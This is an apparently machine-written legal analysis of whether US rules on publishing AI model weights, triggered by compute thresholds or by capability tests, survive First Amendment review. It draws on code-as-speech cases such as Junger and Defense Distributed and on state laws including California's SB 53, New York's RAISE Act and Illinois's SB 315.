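# Compute Thresholds and Capability Triggers for AI Weight Release Rules under the First Amendment

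## Model weights, release rules and the two kinds of trigger

Model weights are the numerical parameters, set during training, that determine how an artificial intelligence (AI) model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish them so that anyone can download, run and modify the model, which is called open-weight release. A weight release rule is a law that bans open-weight release, requires a license for it or sets conditions on it.

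A rule on releasing model weights needs a trigger, meaning the fact about a model that brings it under the law. A compute threshold covers a model if its training took more than a stated number of arithmetic operations. A cost threshold is based on what the training cost or what the developer earns. A capability trigger covers a model if evaluators find through testing that it can do a specified dangerous thing or help a person do it. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and publishing weights may count as speech. If it does, the choice of trigger affects how strictly a court reviews the law as well as which models the law covers.

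### What a developer gives away by publishing weights

A language model consists of a program and a very long list of numbers called weights. People write and read the program's source code, which sets out the structure of the calculation. Training produces the weights by adjusting them over a huge number of examples until the outputs come close to what the developer wanted, and a person who opens the resulting file sees only numbers. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Unbundling AI Openness*, treat source code and weights as separate components of an AI system that a developer can open or close independently. The difference may matter in law. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that humans use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights work mainly as instructions for machines. Vagle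 (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, regards the question as unsettled.

With hosted access, the user sends a prompt through a website or an application programming interface (API, a channel through which one program calls another) and gets an answer back, but never holds the weights. The developer can watch for misuse, block an account or quickly shut off access for everyone, as Anthropic did in June 2026. On the evening of 12 June, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, directed the company to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*). The next day the Chinese developer Z.ai released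 GLM-5.2, a model that any business can download and run on its own hardware. The US government later reversed its order. If Anthropic had already published the weights of its two models, the order could not have recalled the copies people had downloaded.

The US government's fullest study of the subject is *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency. It describes the consequences of releasing weights. Users can fine-tune the model, or train it a little further on new data, with far less money and skill than they would need to build one from scratch. Fine-tuning can also remove the developer's safeguards. Users can run the model on their own machines, which helps protect privacy but makes misuse harder to monitor. The developer cannot rescind access. Even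 if a distribution site such as Hugging Face deletes its copy, people who already have the file can share it by other routes. Mistral AI, for example, published its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls.

Large or heavily used models, however, are more likely to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can receive takedown requests. Legal pressure after release may therefore have some effect on the use of a very large model, but almost none on a small one. Even for the large model, the effect would fall far short of a recall.

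### The duties that a trigger can switch on

A threshold takes effect only through the duty it triggers, and the duties in current proposals differ a good deal in how they affect publication.

A duty to report requires the developer to tell the government or the public about its safety plan, its test results or an accident. The developer remains free to publish the weights, though compelling it to speak raises a separate First Amendment question. A duty to test also leaves the developer free to publish if the testing can happen at any time. If the law requires the tests to be finished before publication, the developer must wait.

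A law that requires developers to guard their model weights against theft can work as a ban on publishing them, even if it never mentions publication, because a developer cannot keep weights from thieves and also post them on the internet. To avoid this, the statute has to provide that the duty ends when the developer chooses to publish.

The remaining two duties explicitly restrict publication. A licence requirement forbids release until an official approves it, which makes it a prior restraint (a requirement to get permission before speaking). A prohibition forbids release entirely.

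One bill can attach different triggers to different duties. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises a draft federal bill that Anthropic has circulated. Under the framework behind the bill, developers would have to test models, publish safety plans and report incidents only if they train very large models and also pass a revenue or research-spending threshold. To block a release, the Commerce Department would need to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to halt the model. It could do so only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

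The House discussion draft of June 2026 is closer to a reporting rule. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) lists its requirements as a published safety plan, an independent audit every six months and disclosure of the assessed risks before each new model is released, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The disclosure requirement affects when a developer can publish a model, but the developer may go ahead once it has made the disclosure.

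### Measuring compute and measuring capability

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of the kind computers do with decimal numbers. For a language model there is a standard approximation:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of active parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments into which developers split text. N counts only active parameters because many models use only part of their weights to process each token, and the unused weights require almost no arithmetic. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter per token. Processing a token takes roughly 2 operations for each active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through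 the same calculation to find out how each weight should change, which takes about twice as many operations and adds 4.

The formula omits some computation, such as the extra arithmetic that long documents require and the failed runs before the successful one, so a statute has to specify what counts. But a developer chooses N and D before training starts, so it can know on the first day whether the model will exceed a compute threshold.

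A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, or can help a person do. Evaluators concerned with biological weapons might start with questions about laboratory technique with known answers, then ask the model to find the fault in an experimental procedure. In the most expensive kind of study, they give one group of novices the model and another group only a search engine, and compare how far each gets with a harmless stand-in task. They score the result against a baseline, such as the performance of trained specialists. A capability trigger is a legal rule that applies when an evaluation produces a specified score or finding. The result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to bring out the most a model can do, because a dangerous model can look harmless when the testers do not try very hard. Developers can run these evaluations only after they have done at least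 some of the training.

Open-weight release makes capability testing harder because the public can alter the model after evaluators have tested it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, tried to address this in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". The definition, which NTIA reproduces, covers a model that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. One example is substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model can meet the definition even if it has safeguards. The definition also requires at least tens of billions of parameters, so this mostly capability-based test includes a minimum size.

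### Two invented models

Two models will serve as a running example. Both are invented, and no real developer has trained either.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 400 billion | 40 billion |
| Training tokens | 80 trillion | 20 trillion |
| Training compute | about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP | about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Biology | developer filtered dangerous biology out of the training data | developer specialised the model in biology |
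| Compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP | caught | missed |
| Biological capability trigger | missed | caught |

The formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^13) = 1.92 × 10^26 for Model A and 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^24 for Model B. Model A took forty times as much compute as Model B, which used less than a twentieth of the threshold amount. A law with a 10^26 threshold would restrict Model A and let anyone publish Model B. A law with a biological capability trigger would do the reverse.

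The example assumes that the filtering worked, that the tests are accurate for both models, and that nobody teaches Model A the missing biology after downloading it. Model A could also be dangerous in other ways. It might be very good at breaking into computers, for instance, which a biological trigger would not detect. The example shows only that a smaller model can pose a particular danger that a larger one does not. That is a problem here because a takedown after release would be less likely to reach Model B, the smaller model.

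### How closely courts look

US courts examine some laws more skeptically than others. If a city requires every restaurant to have a second fire exit and an owner sues, the court applies rational-basis review, which requires only a reasonable link between the rule and a legitimate aim. The city nearly always wins. A weight release rule would probably get the same review if publishing weights were not speech at all. Whether the First Amendment applies to an activity is called the question of coverage.

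A city ban on loudspeakers in residential streets after ten at night does restrict speech, but it is content-neutral because neither the rule nor its justification depends on the subject or message of the speech. It applies equally to a campaign speech and an ice-cream jingle. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to such a rule, which means it must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

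A city that allows garden signs advertising garage sales but bans ones about elections has a content-based rule, because an inspector has to read a sign to know whether it is legal. Courts apply strict scrutiny to such rules, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive effective means, and the government usually loses.

A speaker-based rule singles out some speakers. If a school board rents its hall to every local group except the teachers' union, the rule doesn't mention any message, but the board probably objects to what the union would say. Such a rule is suspect when the choice of speaker stands in for a preference about content. The suspicion is weaker when the distinction has another genuine basis, such as a higher rental fee for groups that bring a thousand people. There is no separate fourth level of review for these cases.

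A compute threshold at first resembles the loudspeaker rule, since it measures how much arithmetic went into a model, regardless of what the model is about. But very few companies can reach 10^26 FLOP, so it may also single out speakers. A capability trigger depends on whether a model can supply, for example, instructions for growing a pathogen, so it starts to resemble a rule that depends on what a sign says. Both comparisons are open to dispute. Early on, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT 2024), a civil liberties group, told NTIA that First Amendment limits might require it to tailor any intervention on open models.

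### Whether any US law now forbids release above a threshold

As of early December 2026, the answer appears to be no.

Federal law came closest in January 2025, when BIS added an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains that the control exempted closed models below 10^26 operations and all open-weight models. A developer above that threshold could therefore have escaped the control by publishing its weights, which is roughly the opposite of how a weight release rule works. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the wider regulation. A replacement in force since 19 November 2026 removed the weights control, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The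 Cloud* (2026).

The federal testing programme does not fill the gap. It is voluntary, and The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* cites unnamed sources who said the White House told companies in August that the programme would exclude open-weight models. The government had still not published the framework in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the models it covers among the things the public did not know.

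State law on publishing weights is less certain. Graylin and Rosenwasser count three state laws as steps towards review of frontier models before release: California's SB 53, in force since January 2026; New York's RAISE Act, which starts in 2027; and Illinois's SB 315, which passed in May 2026. They mention incident reporting under the California and Illinois laws but no ban on publishing weights, though their survey is brief and may have missed a clause.

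Congress may change the law. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted federal power to stop unsafe models and override state AI laws. The House effort was also unfinished on 1 December. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without her Republican co-author.

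## Whether publishing model weights counts as speech

A court must decide whether the First Amendment covers publishing model weights before it can decide how strictly to review a rule on their release. If publishing weights is not speech, a compute threshold and a capability trigger would probably both pass rational-basis review, and legislators could choose between them on practical grounds. The choice matters constitutionally only if publishing weights is at least partly speech.

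A court could hold that publishing model weights is speech and still uphold a rule restricting it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court treated DVD-unlocking software as speech but upheld the law against distributing it. If a court holds that publishing weights is not speech, however, the developer cannot challenge the rule's compute threshold or capability trigger under the First Amendment.

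No court appears to have ruled on model weights yet, so lawyers on both sides argue from cases about ordinary computer code.

### The encryption cases

Each federal appeals court's rulings bind only its own region, called a circuit, so circuits can disagree. The slogan "code is speech" comes largely from two disputes over encryption in the 1990s. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) reexamined both for the Third Circuit and found that they support the slogan less than its users assume.

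Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. Export rules listed encryption software alongside munitions, and the State Department refused him permission to publish either the source code or the paper that described it. In 1999 a divided Ninth Circuit panel sided with him against the licensing rules. The majority relied on evidence that cryptographers write source code for each other to read, and that they use it to state hypotheses precisely and to review each other's results.

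The ruling was narrow. The panel expressed no opinion on object code, the machine-readable translation of source code that a computer runs, because it had no evidence about expressive uses of object code. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, read the decision as holding that object code is not expressive, which goes further than the panel did. The ruling also has no legal force, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges. As Rozenshtein recounts, the government settled with Bernstein before they could decide.

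In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a professor wanted to post encryption source code on his website to show how computers work. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The judges compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. Unlike the Ninth Circuit, they did not ask whether anyone used this code expressively. They considered its ability to encrypt messages only when choosing the level of scrutiny, which they set at intermediate. They then sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met that standard.

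### The printable gun files

Defense Distributed is a Texas company that publishes computer files for making guns on a 3D printer. Its best-known design is the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. Someone with a consumer-grade printer can turn a downloaded design into a working firearm within hours (von Sohsten, 2026, *Is Code Protected Speech?*).

In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give certain digital files to anyone in the state who lacks a gun manufacturer's licence. The law covers design files, and other code or instructions in the form of a digital model, if a person may use them to program a 3D printer to make a gun or a gun part. It defines the forbidden files partly by what someone can make with them, so it has something in common with a capability trigger. Defense Distributed sued together with the Second Amendment Foundation, some of whose members wanted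 the files.

In February 2026 the Third Circuit rejected the plaintiffs' argument that all computer code is speech and affirmed the dismissal of their case. Judge Krause accepted that the First Amendment can cover code but held that a court may not assume that it does, because all code is functional. Whoever invokes the First Amendment must show that the particular use of the code involves communicating ideas. She placed "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent" outside the First Amendment.

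She rejected the musical score analogy because nobody has a purely functional use for a score, and writing one does not make a machine carry out a task. She also noted that almost any conduct can teach somebody something. Robbing a bank can teach others how to do it, an example she took from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, but nobody has a free speech right to rob a bank. She considered navigational charts a closer comparison. Courts have treated them as technical products outside the First Amendment even though they convey information.

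A court in the Third Circuit now has to look at five things:

1. the technical nature of the code, for example whether it is source code or object code;
2. how people use it in context;
3. who is communicating with whom, since a person may be addressing another person or only a machine;
4. what purpose the code serves;
5. what, if anything, it communicates.

The complaint failed before the judges could apply this list to the files, partly because the plaintiffs never identified which files New Jersey had restricted. They listed file formats without explaining which were design files and which were ready for a printer, and they included plain text files about federal gun laws, even though anyone may still send those files to New Jersey. The complaint also referred to files "concerning" the Liberator pistol, a description broad enough to include a history of the gun.

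The plaintiffs also said too little about what the files express, even for files the law does restrict. They alleged that the files were an important expression of technical, scientific, artistic and political matter, but the panel treated this as a conclusion without supporting facts. The trial judge had earlier told the plaintiffs what details he needed and invited them to add those details, but they chose not to amend their complaint.

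The court therefore never decided whether gun design files are speech. Judge Krause remarked that such files may not divide neatly into source code and object code. She also left open how strict the review would be if they were speech, and whether the New Jersey law is content-based or a prior restraint. *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* (Knapp, 2026) describes the decision as upholding the law, but the panel affirmed the dismissal of a complaint without testing the law against the First Amendment. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), by contrast, presents the ruling as improving technology companies' chances of protection for their code. That is fair compared with having no rule in the Third Circuit, but a developer would do better under *Junger*.

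The panel did decide one point that could help drafters of a capability trigger. The plaintiffs argued that the law was too vague to obey, because a file that one programmer may use to print a gun is useless to another. Judge Krause answered that whether a file can program a printer to make a gun is a question of fact, and that juries routinely settle hard factual questions. So a legislature can apparently define a forbidden file by what it can do. But proving that a model gives a novice serious help with a pathogen is much harder than proving that a file can produce a gun, which a prosecutor can do by printing one.

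### The petition to the Supreme Court

The plaintiffs have asked the Supreme Court to take the case (No. 26-184). Their lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), raise two questions in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*. The first is whether the lawsuit belonged in Texas or New Jersey, which two appeals courts have answered differently. The second is whether code that communicates something automatically counts as speech, or does so only once the plaintiff has shown further signs that it is expressive.

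Blackman and Flores argue that the Third Circuit analyzed the code question in the wrong order. Under *Junger*, a court first accepts that source code is speech, then considers what the code does when deciding whether the government may regulate it. The Third Circuit considers function at the start and may never reach the question of regulation. Blackman and Flores compare code to threats and incitement, which also have harmful practical effects. Judges still treat those as speech and ask when the government may punish them. The lawyers add that a plaintiff may now need something close to an expert report to get past the opening stage of a lawsuit, before either side has gathered evidence.

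Their claim of a wider consensus is weaker. They cite *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022), in which the D.C. Circuit observed that every appeals court to address the issue had treated writing and sharing code as protected speech, but they acknowledge that nobody in that case disputed First Amendment coverage. They do show that the Third Circuit's test has started to spread. Two weeks after that court's decision, a federal judge in Florida adopted its five factors and denied CTRLPew temporary relief because the company's filings lacked the facts needed to apply them. California's attorney general had sued CTRLPew earlier that month for distributing printable-gun files, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bonta 'Ghost Gun' Blueprint Suit Draws First Amendment Challenge* (2026).

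As of early December 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court had not decided whether to hear *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). The docket shows that New Jersey at first waived its right to respond. The Court requested a response on 24 September, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November. The request suggests that at least one justice wanted to hear from the state, but it is only weak evidence that the Court will take the case.

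Even a win for Defense Distributed might not settle much about weights. The Court could take the case only to resolve the dispute over Texas and New Jersey. If it did reach the code question and adopted the test Defense Distributed's lawyers propose, which is whether code communicates with human beings, the publisher of a model would still have to show that weights do. The lawyers' point that gun files make nothing without software, materials and human judgment also applies to weights, which are similarly inert until somebody loads them into a program.

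### The argument that weights are not speech

Rozenshtein made the case against coverage in April 2024, and made it again that summer with Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They were defending SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of very large models that the governor later vetoed. Put together, the two articles make roughly this argument:

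1. Code is speech only when people use it to communicate with other people.
2. Nobody writes a model's weights.
3. Nobody can read them.
4. People share weights mainly in order to run the model.
5. Publishing weights is therefore not normally speech.

The main reply comes from Michel Paradis, a lawyer who also teaches at Columbia. His *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024) disputes the claims about authorship, readability and use, but only for language models. He assumes that the weights of a model trained on protein folding or the moves of Go get whatever protection scientific data gets. This limit could matter a great deal for Model B, the smaller of the two invented models. His argument applies if the developer trained it on biology papers and textbooks, but offers the developer no special protection if the training data were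 mostly protein sequences. A model trained on such data might still be among those that worry legislators most.

Rozenshtein uses the premise about communication to address the objection that weights convey information because an expert can learn a lot by running and probing them. He borrows his answer from Kerr, who imagined the inventor of a new kind of padlock. The best way to explain the lock is to hand one over and let the other person take it apart, but that does not make padlocks speech. If it did, everything in the world would be speech about itself.

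This seems right, but Rozenshtein sets a stricter test than the Third Circuit later did. He would treat code as speech only where its expressive function outweighs its functional role, while Judge Krause excluded only code with no expressive purpose, use or intent. If a few dozen researchers study a set of weights and a million people just run them, the weights fail Rozenshtein's test but might pass hers.

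An optimisation algorithm sets every number in a model's weights, so nobody literally writes them. Paradis replies that people decide what the algorithm learns from by choosing the training data, filtering it and giving some sources more influence than others. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts will answer differently from one trained on MSNBC, and developers in China remove politically unwelcome material from training data for this reason. Paradis relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media feeds, in which the Supreme Court said that expressive activity includes "presenting a curated compilation of speech originally created by others." The Court applied this even to curation done by algorithms on a huge scale.

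The best argument that publishing weights is speech is that developers curate the training data, though the analogy to a curated social media feed is imperfect. A person who opens a feed sees the posts the company selected, while someone who downloads weights sees none of the training documents, and the developer may never have disclosed what they were. The argument is also stronger for some developers than for others. A court could easily see editorial judgment in a model built to represent a political philosophy. A company that gathered most of the public internet and removed duplicates has a weaker claim. Model A's developer made a selection when it filtered dangerous biology out of the training data, but it did so to stop the model from doing something, and it is not clear that this counts as expressing a view.

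Nobody disputes that model weights are hard for people to read. Rozenshtein compares the source code of a toy model with its weights. Anyone who knows basic Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer cannot interpret the weights. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein add in their Lawfare article that leading researchers needed months and a great deal of computation just to begin to understand a medium-sized model.

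Paradis answers that people cannot read most electronic speech in its raw form either. The pits on a CD and the pulses in a fibre-optic cable mean nothing to a listener until a machine decodes them, and no court has treated a recording as less protected for that reason. Decoding a CD reproduces the song that the musicians recorded, whereas running a language model produces new text that nobody composed. Paradis accepts that models abstract from their sources far more than a recording does, and that they generally do not convey discrete ideas the way a sentence does. But he sees no reason why either fact should matter under existing law, since instrumental music has no literal meaning and still gets full protection.

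Salib and his co-authors rely on a Supreme Court test that treats conduct as expressive if someone meant to convey a particular message and viewers would probably understand it. Raw weights plainly fail this test. But the test may be too demanding to support their argument, because the Court held in *Hurley* (1995), a dispute over who could march in a parade, that protected expression need not have a narrow, articulable message. Paradis admits that the doctrine could instead narrow. Justice Alito suggested in a separate opinion in *NetChoice* that strict scrutiny should be reserved for laws aimed at the expression of discrete ideas.

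Rozenshtein regards weights as part of the instructions for running a model. Paradis thinks this confuses two components, because the algorithms are the instructions and the weights are the data they operate on. Since courts have let governments restrict instructions for making drugs or evading taxes, he expects laws on AI algorithms to face only intermediate scrutiny, while laws on weights face strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but probably not its weights, because people write algorithms and can discuss them as research.

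Calling weights data may help Paradis less than he hopes. Rozenshtein compares weights to the raw output of a seismograph, which is just as dull to read but which the First Amendment may protect as scientific information. He responds that people rarely use weights to describe anything and instead use them to make a computer do something. The Third Circuit's discussion of navigational charts, two years later, supports the same view. A trained person can read the data in a chart, unlike the data in a weights file, yet Judge Krause cited decisions treating charts as products. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion, calling weights "predominantly functional" and their distribution conduct.

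For an ordinary release, the argument against First Amendment coverage seems stronger. It is a less reliable guide to how a lawsuit would go, because the Third Circuit's test depends on facts and a careful developer can plead them. The developer could name the exact files, explain how it chose the training data, and show that researchers open the weights to study how the model represents concepts, attaching a paper in which its own staff do this. That would probably be enough to get past the opening stage, since "predominantly functional" does not mean purely functional. A developer who posted a file with no explanation would have much less to plead. In the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, the question is open because the *Bernstein* opinion was withdrawn. A developer in the Sixth Circuit would start from *Junger*, though that case was about source code, which people can read.

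### Users and listeners

A developer can also invoke the First Amendment without claiming that weights are its own speech. People use models to write, research and argue, and the Constitution protects these activities. Rozenshtein draws a comparison to the sale of video games. In his view, a game's object code is not protected speech, but the government still could not ban the game, because a ban would stop people from playing it. A restriction on weights might similarly violate users' rights if it prevented them from using the model.

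He doubts that it usually would. Most people use models through a hosted service and never need the weights. This is partly right, but hosted access doesn't fully replace having the weights. A journalist with confidential documents may want a model on her own computer, and a hosted service can cut its users off, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Users could also argue that fine-tuning is how they make a model write what they want.

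The argument may secure only limited protection. In Lawfare, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein describe general AI systems as tools for producing expression, and argue that tools receive some protection but less than speech itself. They compare regulating these systems to a burn ban in a dry year, which is lawful even though it stops protesters from burning effigies, and they expect such regulation to face intermediate scrutiny at most. Mark and Scher also treat a model as its user's tool, so they think the First Amendment protects text a person makes with it, but they give the model itself no speech rights. Trevino and Nikolich accept that listeners have rights in a model's outputs but decline to extend those rights to its parameters.

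Users' rights are also a more limited basis for a challenge, because they depend on what the rule takes away and what it leaves available. Users would have a better case against a ban on every large model than against a ban that removed one model with a dangerous capability but left comparable models available.

Rozenshtein also mentions that a person might publish weights to protest AI regulation, so that the act of publishing is itself the message. Few releases are likely to be protests of this kind. The First Amendment would apply to those that are, but Rozenshtein expects the government to win if it has an important interest unrelated to silencing the protest and restricts no more expression than it needs to.

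### What each answer means for the trigger

Suppose first that a court holds that weights are not speech and that users' rights don't bring them under the First Amendment either. The developer of Model A could object that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP covers its model even though the model has no dangerous biology capabilities. That objection would fail because a rule can cover many harmless cases and still pass rational-basis review. A capability trigger based on imperfect tests would pass too.

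The First Amendment limits what the trigger can be even if a court decides that weights are not speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a law restricting the sale of data about doctors' prescriptions. As Judge Krause reads the case, the justices assumed that the data was a mere commodity but still ruled against the law because the state was trying to suppress marketing messages it disliked. A trigger covering models that are good at criticising the government would fail for a similar reason, as Salib and his co-authors also argue. A trigger based on a model's ability to help grow pathogens runs little risk of this.

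If weights are instead partly expressive and partly functional, a law aimed at what a model does could face intermediate scrutiny, as in *Junger* and *Corley*. To defend a compute threshold, the government would have to explain why the threshold should stop the release of Model A when Model B is the one that can help with a biological weapon. The reach of a capability trigger would be easier to justify. The harder task would be to persuade the court that the trigger targets the model's function rather than the information it gives people.

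Paradis concludes that if weights are pure speech, laws on the size, development or dissemination of language models must all survive strict scrutiny. That would include a compute threshold, which is a law about size. But courts apply intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral rules even when the activity is undoubtedly speech, as with a city rule against using campaign loudspeakers after ten at night. A court could therefore accept everything Paradis argues about curation and encoding and still apply intermediate scrutiny to a compute threshold, though it might apply strict scrutiny to a trigger that depends on whether a model can explain how to grow a pathogen. The choice of trigger would matter most in this situation, because it could determine the level of review and perhaps the outcome.

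Legislators cannot know which answer a court will give, but drafting for the mixed answer is probably sensible. The courts in both *Junger* and *Corley* adopted it, and a developer who pleads its facts well could plausibly persuade even a court in the Third Circuit to do the same.

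## Compute and cost thresholds as content-neutral, speaker-based rules

If a court accepts that publishing model weights is at least partly speech, it must then choose a level of review for the release rule. If the rule uses a compute threshold, the government will argue for intermediate scrutiny on the ground that a count of arithmetic operations has nothing to do with the content of a model's output. The developer can reply that the rule singles out speakers, because only a handful of companies ever reach the threshold, and that lawmakers chose the threshold because large models can output dangerous information. If either argument persuades the court that the rule rests on a preference about content, strict scrutiny applies.

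Most American compute thresholds are paired with a second threshold, based on either training cost or company revenue. The second threshold is harder to defend than the compute threshold.

### The thresholds and their duties

American lawmakers keep choosing 10^26 operations, but they have attached that figure to quite different duties.

Executive Order 14110 required companies above a compute threshold to tell the federal government about their training plans, their security for the weights and the results of their safety tests. The order set a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data (strings of DNA or protein letters).

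The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2025 export rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, set a licensing threshold of 10^26 operations. It exempted published weights, consistent with a much older feature of US export law. Section 734.7 of the export regulations treats software as published once the public can get it without restrictions on redistribution, and published software generally falls outside the controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* links this exclusion, and a similar one for "informational materials" in sanctions law, to First Amendment values of free access to information.

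The exclusion looks odd from a security point of view, but it makes more sense if the aim is to keep export officials away from public speech. But Section 734.7 still keeps controls on gun files posted online in a form ready for a 3D printer. The government has already narrowed the exclusion for files that people use to make something, and it might try the same with weights.

The weights control had little practical effect. In May 2025, the month the licence requirements took effect, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

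California's SB 53, as reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), has two tiers. Anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish a short transparency report when deploying a model, covering matters like supported languages and intended uses. A "large" frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish and follow a safety framework and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk.

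In SB 53, "deploying" a model includes making it available for copying and modification, so the term covers open-weight release. The developer can post the report on the same day as the weights, so the law does not delay a release if the report is ready. The drafters also kept the duty to guard weights against theft from becoming a ban on publishing them by requiring the framework to cover security only for *unreleased* weights.

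New York at first went much further. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or a model's autonomous criminal conduct. "Deploy" again included copying, so the ban covered weight release. It applied to developers that met the compute threshold and limited what they could publish under an open-ended standard of risk.

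An amending bill in the New York State Senate (2026) removed the ban by replacing the whole article with something close to California's law. It keeps one condition on release. From January 2027, no large frontier developer may deploy a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers the company's identity, owners and contact details. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

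The engrossed text (the version that includes the chamber's amendments) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, SB 315, has a similar clause. The governor signed the act on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). These clauses are mild weight release rules because they set a condition on release. Under both texts, the developer files a form and pays, and no official has to approve the model.

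| Measure | Threshold | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | report to the federal government |
| Export rule of January 2025 (not enforced) | 10^26 operations, closed weights only | get a licence before export |
| SB 53, frontier developers | 10^26 operations | publish a transparency report; report serious incidents |
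| SB 53, large frontier developers | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | also publish and follow a safety framework |
| RAISE Act, original | 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost, with a $5 million route for distilled models | do not deploy if the risk is unreasonable |
| RAISE Act, amended | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | publish a safety framework; file and pay before deploying |
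| SB 315 | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | as in New York, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 |

Reporting duties raise a separate First Amendment question because they compel companies to speak. That question is now before the Ninth Circuit in a suit by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) against California's training-data disclosure law, AB 2013. Experts cited in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* fear that a broad ruling for the company could also undo the disclosure duties in all three states.

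### Operations, training cost and revenue

The number of operations used to train a model is a historical fact, so it does not change when computing prices fall or the developer's revenue rises. Under SB 53, the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. But a hobbyist who downloads and fine-tunes a frontier model does not become a frontier developer, because the statute covers only a person who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computation.

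Training cost depends on market prices as well as on the model. The original RAISE Act priced the final training run at average US cloud rates on the day training began. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Model A, the larger of the two hypothetical models, took 1.92 × 10^26 operations, or about 133 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the run costs $267 million and the Act covers it, but at 70 cents an hour, it costs $93 million and falls outside the Act. Two developers could therefore publish identical weights a few years apart, and the Act would bind only the earlier one.

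Legislators may want a cost threshold to keep a rule from covering ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. California legislators added a $100 million cost test to SB 1047, which was later vetoed, because critics feared that a fixed number of operations would cover more of these models over time.

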